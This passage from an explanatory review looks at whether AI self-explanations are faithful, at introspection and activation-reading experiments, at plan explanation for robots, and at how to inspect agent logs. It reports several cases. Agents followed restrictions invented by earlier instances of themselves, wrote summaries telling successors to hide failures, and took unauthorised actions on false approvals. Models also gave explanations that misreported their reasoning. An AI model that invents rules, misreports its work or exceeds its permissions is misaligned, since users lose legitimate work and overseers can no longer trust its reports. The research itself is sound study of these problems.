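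Hint tests are also becoming less useful. Mayne and colleagues point out that the tests work only on models that fall for the hints, which newer models do less often. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so the test can't show whether its explanations of ordinary answers are good.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced the answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To make the computation easier to interpret, they trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features contributed to which others as an answer was produced.

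For 36 + 59, the researchers found two pathways running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which people wrote. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps produced correct sums, and no text describes those steps.

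The explanation doesn't match the computation, but it still predicts the model's behaviour quite well. Someone who believes that the model carries the 1 will correctly predict most of its answers, just as "the postcode takes off 4 points" still predicted a bank's scores after the bank had switched to a table. But the explanation would mislead someone who wanted to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, because its rough estimate can be off even when there is nothing to carry.

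A model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, consistent with the written reasoning. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

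These are selected cases, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, it captures only part of the computation. They checked their main conclusions by suppressing features in the original model and observing how its output changed. The cases are good evidence that a model can describe a calculation it did not perform, but they cannot show how often this happens.

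### The argument that models cannot know

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model produces explanations through the same process as answers, and that this process gives it no information about how it reached an earlier answer. An accurate explanation would then be either a lucky guess or a sensible inference that an outsider could also make. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made.

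A model can write a fluent explanation without any access to the computation behind its answer, but the argument's conclusion that it has no such access is too strong. When a model writes a new word, parts of the network called attention layers can use the internal states it computed for earlier words, including the states that led to its answer. These states are not an orderly record like MYCIN's history tree, and the model may not use them, as in the addition example. But they contain some information about how the model reached its answer, so experiments are needed to find out whether its explanations use that information.

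### Predicting a model from its explanations

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues' prediction test. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on questions from seven datasets. In six of these, the models had to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people.

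Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar questions, for a total of 7,000, and five other language models served as observers. Reading the explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The NSG, or share of the possible improvement, was 11% to 37%, so observers made about a third fewer mistakes with the best explanations.

Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models sometimes changed their answers from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's explanations reached 35.6%, so they left out much that an observer could have used.

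An explanation might help predict a model's answers just because it mentions sensible considerations. If most models rely on chest pain to diagnose heart disease, an explanation from any of them could help predict the others' answers. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
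|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than those from an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which only the model itself had seen, but the Gemma 3 models do not write traces and also had the advantage. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

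The table also shows that little of the benefit depends on that knowledge, since another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the improvement. Most of what an observer learned from a self-explanation could therefore have come from another competent model explaining the same case. Self-explanations still help people predict the model, but the improvement is weak evidence that they describe the model's internal process.

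Some explanations misled observers. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Small models were the worst, at 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, while most of the larger ones were between 6% and 8%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

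This looks like a model concealing a preference about gender. Mayne and colleagues looked for a general pattern of such concealment and mostly didn't find one. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The researchers suggest that models mostly had trouble putting the most relevant considerations into words. But the moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of any dataset, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

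The questions all had two possible answers, and the observers were language models, not people. The models had no obvious reason to hide anything, and the worst cases are hard to judge from an average, as the paper acknowledges. A user who asks why a chatbot recommended a particular lawyer is asking a harder question than any in the study.

### Experiments on introspection

If a model can explain its own answers better than an observer can, that suggests introspection, meaning knowledge of its own internal states that an observer could not get from outside. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for introspection by asking models to predict their own answers. The researchers might ask a model what the second letter of its reply to a prompt would be, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, and then give it the prompt and check the prediction.

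Before being trained on examples of their own behaviour, models predicted it about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. This training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, a generally weaker model, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour.

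*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a gap like this may come from other differences between the two models, such as GPT-4o being less suited to learning Llama's habits. Binder and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match. However, the models' ability to predict their own behaviour did not extend to longer outputs such as stories.

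Even if a language model really can predict its own answers, that doesn't mean it can explain why it gives them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict the second letter of its reply may work out the reply internally and then read off the letter. A person can similarly predict that they would refuse a dish with coriander without knowing what causes the dislike.

Plunkett and colleagues tested more directly whether models can say why they made a choice. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), they trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, like the weights in the bank's formula. The models could then report those weights accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found something similar in a simple setting, and that the parts of the network that represented a model's preferences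 overlapped with those that produced its reports. This is the best evidence that a model can sometimes report what drives its choices. However, Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to test for such observation directly. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a control text to get a pattern representing capitals. When Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts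 about 20% of the time, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the rest of what they wrote, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as if the model had written it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its output therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is evidence against the claim that models have no access to their processing.

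Critics doubt that these results amount to much self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could often detect that something had happened but not identify what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

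Detecting an injection may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations reached 99.1%, and beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model could find it without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

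None of the injection experiments required a model to explain an ordinary decision. To explain why it recommended one drug over another, a model would have to identify the causes among many internal states, none of which an experimenter had made unusually strong.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues tried to train faithful explanation directly. Their method uses the inserted-word test as a source of rewards:

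1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a hint, ask again, and note whether the answer changed.
3. Show the model the altered question with its new answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
4. Check by program whether each explanation mentions the insertion.
5. Give a reward of 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if it did neither. Otherwise give 0.
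6. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" into the question changes the answer to "to take credit", an explanation earns the reward only if it mentions the secrecy. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so always mentioning the insertion would earn no more than never mentioning it.

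The researchers trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on two kinds of insertion. For random words, Phi-CCT (the correlation between influence and mention) rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints about someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the score rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. A model with a score of 0.664 would be right about 83 times in 100 if its errors were evenly divided between the two kinds of case, compared with 50 for guessing.

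The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to the other kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions, or about 59 right in 100 by the same calculation. Training Llama on opinions did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This makes the method less useful to users, who want to know about influences that nobody thought to include in the training.

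Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to detect this influence well, but when asked for an explanation, they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

Two problems make the results hard to interpret. The labels marking which insertions mattered came from the model before training, so part of the improvement may have come from its answers shifting towards the old labels. The paper also gives the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting opinions and for disclosing them, which would be quite a coincidence and may be a reporting error.

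A model can also learn to give correct reports for the wrong reasons. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks. The reports became accurate, but when the researchers changed a signal directly, the reports often did not change to match, because the models had learned to rely on something else. Including such changes in the training reduced the problem, but not for neurons or layers that the training had left out.

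### Reading internal states out in words

Another approach is to translate the model's activations into English instead of relying on the model's own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced one such method, called an NLA, under the heading "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of a language model. The first receives an activation from a single layer and writes a few short phrases about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, on the principle that any information the second copy recovers must be in the phrases. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

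Natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that the model would not say. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a text, such as its author's age group or native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

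Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to identify the activation, so the second claim could be false without lowering the score.

Some evidence supports the objection. When Anthropic's researchers deleted claims from the descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, so the second copy evidently made some use of claims that were nearly right. The share of invented claims did not fall during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system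 whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple classifiers were better at determining what the activations represented.

Another way to test an explanation is to change the model's internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active as it produced "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento", which suggests that the Texas features had contributed to the original answer.

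Anthropic's researchers also used tests of this kind on NLAs. At a line break in a rhyming poem, the NLA's description referred to a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The next line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

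Šekrst and Geld accept this advice for ordinary behaviour but think it fails in the most important case, when a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted, because there may be no independent record to check a description against. Their argument is a sound criticism of the reconstruction score, but NLAs are still useful when their descriptions lead researchers to successful interventions. An untested description should carry little more weight than the model's own explanation, even though it comes from inside the network.

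### People make up reasons too

A common reply is that people are no better. In experiments reviewed by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what influences their judgments, and instead rely on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

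Šekrst and Geld describe a later experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations differed little from those of people looking at the face they had chosen.

The human evidence is more mixed than these examples suggest. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, and that this comparison cannot show what any one person was able to know. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what people were attending to during a task, which can be reliable, from explanations of why they decided as they did, which require further inference. A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues found that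 people's reports of their choices drew on both internal evidence and misleading feedback, and that the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Lindsey's test with "bread" points to a similar mixture in models.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. People usually accept the reasons a judge or a loan officer gives, even though nobody can check those reasons against the person's neurons. If such reasons are good enough from a person, it seems unfair to demand a full account of the computation from a machine.

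This is a good argument against demanding that every explanation match the internal computation, but a weaker one for accepting a model's explanations on trust. A loan officer who misunderstands their own motives affects only their own customers, but a model can repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it. A model is also much easier to check. A bank can rerun its model as many times as it likes with any fact changed, such as the applicant's postcode, whereas a loan officer can't forget the first decision and decide again.

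## Explaining the actions of planners and agents

Rerunning an agent that has deleted a folder is riskier than rerunning a bank's scoring model. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. An agent also takes many steps between human checks, so an early error can spread before anyone notices it.

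Explaining an action involves more than explaining a single decision. A loan decision depends on a fixed list of facts, while a warehouse robot's left turn depends on its goal, the sequence of steps the turn belongs to, and what its sensors detected at that moment. If someone has since moved the pallet that blocked the robot's way, the turn will look pointless to anyone who checks later.

The timing of a question also matters. Before a robot sets off, a supervisor can ask why it plans to take a particular route and can still stop it. Once it is moving, people nearby want to know where it is going and may have no time to ask. Afterwards, people usually ask why something went wrong, and the answer depends on which records survive.

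### Movement that shows its goal

A robot can preempt some questions by moving in a way that people can interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

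The two can conflict when a robot arm reaches for one of two objects. Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and the robot's target is the right-hand cup. A straight path to it is predictable because most people would expect it. But early in that movement, the hand is still fairly close to the route to the other cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer with Bayes' rule. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so longer paths are exponentially less probable. If only the shortest way of finishing each movement counts, the model simplifies to:

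P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^−(length so far + shortest distance left) / e^−(shortest distance from the start)

In this example the two cups are equally likely at first and equally far from the start, so only the distances left make a difference. Measuring length in units of 10 cm, the observer's belief after the hand has moved 10 cm is:

| First 10 cm of movement | Distance left to right-hand cup | Distance left to left-hand cup | Probability of right-hand cup |
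|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 40 cm | 48.2 cm | 69% |
| Sideways to the right | 44.7 cm | 56.6 cm | 77% |

The sideways start makes the movement nearly 5 cm longer and would surprise an observer who knew the goal, but it reveals the goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and predictable paths using online videos of three characters: a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Of the 432 participants, some drew the path they expected and then rated how well a video matched it, while others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible paths scored higher than predictable ones on a measure that combined how quickly and how accurately people identified the goal (6.75 against 5.73). Predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the person but not for HERB.

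In a follow-up with the robot HERB, all five people interviewed expected a different path, each for a different reason. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model of the observer works only if it matches what that observer considers efficient, and these five people disagreed about that.

A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. When 90 people watched the first half of a movement, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one. They were also more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

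Planning researchers use a third term, explicability. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal. This is nearly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictability, but Chakraborti and colleagues reserve "predictable" for behaviour whose remaining steps an observer can anticipate.

| Property | What the observer knows | What the behaviour lets them do |
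|---|---|---|
| Legible | Several possible goals | Work out which one the robot has |
| Explicable | The goal | Recognise the behaviour as what they expected |
| Predictable, in planning research | The goal and the first steps | Anticipate the remaining steps |

A robot crossing an empty grid from one corner to the opposite one has many equally short routes. All of them are explicable because the observer expects a short route, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take. Once the robot has followed one wall to the next corner, only one short route remains, and its behaviour becomes predictable. A robot that starts with a pointless detour is inexplicable, but the rest of its route may be easy to anticipate.

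These definitions assume that the observer has the right list of possibilities. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds the possibility that the observer does not understand the robot at all. It represents this with an extra model in which every behaviour is equally likely. Behaviour is explicable to the extent that the observer still believes one of the other models after seeing it. In the paper's example, an office manager thinks that a robot delivers either coffee or mail. A path that rules out mail points clearly to coffee, unless the manager also considers that the robot might be emptying the bins or have broken down. This would explain why some people thought that Dragan and Srinivasa's robot was heading for neither object.

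### Correcting the user's model of the task

Explicable behaviour is not always practical, because the plan a user expects may be slow or even impossible. A planner can instead keep its own plan and explain it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observe that a good plan usually looks wrong because the user has a different model of the task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and use of time or other resources. The explanation corrects the user's model, and the best explanation is the smallest correction that makes the plan look optimal.

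More exactly, let R be the planner's model, H the user's model, and π a plan that is as cheap as any in R. An explanation is a set of changes, each of which makes H agree with R on one point. If H′ is the user's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when:

cost of π in H′ = cost of the cheapest plan in H′

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm that can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. Someone asks it to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The user expects the same plan without the tucking, because the user's model lacks three facts:

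1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Fact 1 is enough. Once the user knows it, the shortest plan in their model also has four actions, so the robot's plan is optimal. Fact 2 alone would make things worse, because the user would think the robot had forgotten to lower its torso. Fact 3 alone would change nothing, because the user would still see no need to tuck the arm. To find the smallest explanation, the planner searches through possible corrections to the user's model until it finds one that makes the robot's plan optimal.

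The smallest explanation may stop working if the user later learns fact 2, because the plan will again seem to leave out a step. An explanation with facts 1 and 3 would still work. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, meaning that no further correction can undermine it. It is longer, so a planner has to choose between giving it and giving a shorter explanation that it may have to add to later.

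Neither version mentions that the robot might topple over. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the rule "moving requires a tucked arm" explains why the plan contains a step but not why the rule itself holds.

A follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the approach on people. In the first experiment, 22 participants had to explain a robot's route through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. Those not told to be brief mostly listed every difference between the maps. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Both groups agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many participants in the first group added comments in their own words.

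In the second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. They could give up a few points to see corrections to their map, and those who did mostly judged correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the right answer was "best possible", so a participant who simply trusted the robot would also have been right. The better evidence comes from a few maps where a partial explanation showed only that the route would work, and participants mostly recognised this.

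The experiment also showed that explicable plans can have a higher cost than the robot's own best plans. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the user's map. Plans that already looked optimal on the user's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. These averages come from different sets of maps, so the comparison is rough. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a plan was optimal on their own map, perhaps because checking a route is hard work.

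Some explainers in the first experiment left out information about obstacles that viewers could infer from the robot's success. For example, if the robot has already come through a corridor that the map shows as blocked, viewers can work out that the rubble has gone. An explanation given after the robot acts can therefore be shorter than one given before.

### When the planner does not know what the user believes

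In these experiments, the researchers supplied the participants' maps, so the robot knew exactly what each person believed. Outside the experiments, a robot would have to find out what its user believes. The 2017 paper acknowledges this difficulty but assumes that the user's model is available in the same formal language as the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) considers this assumption unrealistic for robots that help disabled people at home, because users can't be expected to write down all their beliefs about their kitchen.

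When a planner is unsure of the user's model, it can look for one explanation that works for every model it considers possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes such a method, according to its 2026 overview. Such an explanation may tell some users things they already know. Even if the planner knew the user's model exactly, it might still have to choose between explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there may be several smallest explanations, and that people value some of them more than others.

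Besch and colleagues infer the user's belief from the question. If someone asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, they presumably think that it can see one. A language model picks out the object and the action, and the system then searches the robot's own records in order:

1. Does the robot know this type of object?
2. Can it in fact perform the action now?
3. Has it located such an object in the room?
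4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action, or has nobody trained the robot to do it?

The answer reports the first mismatch. The user can then reply that, for example, a drawer recorded as open is actually closed, and the system can correct its record. This addresses a weakness in the original method, which tries to make the user's model match the planner's. If that model is wrong, a successful explanation passes the mistake on to the user.

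*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes another approach, which does not model the user. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, and the planner turns the question into an extra constraint. For example, someone who asks why a delivery robot did not visit the pharmacy first would get a plan in which it does, to compare with the original. The planner does not have to guess the foil, in Miller's sense, because the user supplies it.

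*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner with language models so that users can ask questions about a plan in ordinary words. One model translates the question into a formal query, an algorithm computes the answer, and another model puts it into words. The answers concern conflicts between goals. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The algorithm finds the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met, here dinner and the match, and the smallest sets that could be dropped to make the remaining goals achievable, here either dinner or the match. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to skip the match.

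In one study, 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a much harder afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, but the planner and the language models had no access to these values. One group asked questions in conversation, and the other chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates.

| | Conversation (66 people) | Fixed questions (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
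| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 10 | 9 |
| Questions asked, on average | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans were not significantly better. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of about 0.33). Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from conversation when they engage with it, but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and made better plans. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining conflicts helped.

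Conversation also adds two possible sources of error: interpreting the question and wording the answer. In 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand, the first model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed answer. A bank would risk the same kind of mismatch if it had a language model retell SHAP values as a letter.

### Three accounts of one task

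A classical planner has an explicit model that it can compare with the user's. An agent built on a language model usually has no such model, so its user has to rely on what the agent and the surrounding software recorded.

In an invented case, based on a type of failure that Syed and colleagues list, a user asks an agent to clear out old files, and it deletes every file whose name contains "old", including one called "household budget". There might then be three accounts of the task.

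| Account | What it might contain | What it can omit or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The command that deleted 14 files, and the time | Why the agent chose those files. If the agent ran a script, the log may name the script but not the files it deleted |
| Reasoning trace | "Files with 'old' in the name are probably outdated" | Whatever influenced the agent without appearing in the text, and whether it carried out what it wrote |
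| Closing report | "I removed 14 outdated files" | The guess about names, and the fact that at least one file was in use |

The log is the best evidence of what happened, because the agent did not write it. Only the trace shows the faulty guess, but the user may see just a summary of the trace. In the report, the agent gives the right number of files but calls them all outdated, which it never checked. A user who reads only the report will probably not look for the missing budget until they need it.

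An agent's account of its progress can be wrong in a similar way. In a study reported in *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a developer examined Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents, as it tried to extract a figure from a 2001 journal article. After revising its plan, the system again found the article's web address but failed to get the information, yet it recorded that it was making progress. The developer noticed the error only after comparing this judgement with the details of both attempts.

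### Notes that one agent leaves for the next

Agents that work for a long time fill their context window with the history of their work. The software then has the agent write a summary, discards most of the history, and lets the agent continue from the summary. Often nobody else reads the summary. It is written for the next instance of the agent, but an error in it can affect what that instance does and what it later tells the user.

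*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites two reports from OpenAI about summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such summaries at rates of 2.15% for one model and 0.27% for another, and said better grading lowered the rate in later training. These rates don't cover reports to customers.

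Chu measured a narrower error in agents running on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The agents edited records, prepared reports and changed code, while the software kept an exact list of the actions they were allowed to take. Two AI readers then checked whether the agents' summaries contradicted this list.

| False statement in the summary | Qwen3-8B (1,044 summaries) | gpt-oss-20b (1,094 summaries) |
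|---|---|---|
| An allowed action is forbidden or needs approval | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A forbidden or unapproved action is allowed | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably higher. The AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and when Chu checked a sample by hand, more of the summaries seemed to contain errors than the AI readers had confirmed.

In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent wrote in its summary that he had approved it on the condition that a maintenance window had opened. To test whether such false sentences affected the next agent's actions, Chu restored the test environment to the moment of the summary and ran that agent four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. The agent renamed the folder in two of the runs with the original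 summary and in none of the runs with the filler.

Across two sets of such cases, replacing false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Replacing other sentences made no difference, and agents that kept the full history took no unauthorised actions. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and the whole reduction came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task.

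If the user asks the next agent why it renamed the folder, the agent could answer that Ben Mehta had approved. That answer would be faithful, because the false approval in the agent's notes did lead to the action, but it would also be untrue. Even a perfect test of faithfulness would miss this error, but checking the log would reveal it, because the log recorded the withdrawal.

False restrictions were more common, but their effect was less clear. In the main planned test, the next agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these restrictions followed a rejected request in which the agent had named the wrong target. Removing the sentence did not give the next agent the right target, but rewriting it to state the true permission reduced the number of confirmation requests to 43.

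Many invented restrictions in an earlier set of tasks seem to have begun as guesses in the agents' reasoning. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu changed this to require approval only where the rules or the user's request specified it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The fix depends on someone having written down every required approval.

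### What people need in order to inspect an agent

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Those who spoke as developers wanted step-by-step logs of what each agent knew, which tool it chose and what it passed to the other agents. For users, they tended to recommend a short account of the system's purpose and limits. One participant said that companies list what a product can do but rarely what it can't.

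Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. The "catch-22" in the title is that businesses need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but tend not to ask for it until the system has proved useful. Waiting for demand is a poor policy because an agent's log has to exist before the failure that someone wants to investigate. The interviews are less informative about what ordinary users need, because every participant could also build agents.

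A complete log can still be hard to read. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight developers, who described taking notes and reorganising hundreds of messages to work out what the agents had been trying to do. The developers couldn't judge steps one at a time, because a later step might make up for a failed one.

DiLLS organises agent logs into three layers. The top layer shows each plan, whether its parts succeeded, and why the system revised it. The middle layer summarises the steps taken for each part, and the bottom layer contains the full log. Twelve developers used DiLLS to diagnose one failed task and a plain chronological log to diagnose another, with 20 minutes for each.

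| | DiLLS | Plain log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Share of failures found by all three people who examined the task | 58% | 20% |

The extra failures were mostly bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see when reading one message at a time. But there was no list of correct answers, so some of the failures may not have been real, and no one repaired the agents to see whether the diagnoses were right. The greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy either, because people who read the same summary may make the same mistake.

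A language model writes the summaries in DiLLS, and they can be wrong, like any other account an agent gives of itself. So DiLLS links each summary to the log entries it covers. The developer who doubted that the agents were making progress on the journal article could open those entries and check.

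## Testing whether explanations help people understand a system

It takes a test to find out whether an explanation has improved people's understanding of a system. The developers felt more confident with DiLLS, but people can feel more confident without understanding a system better.

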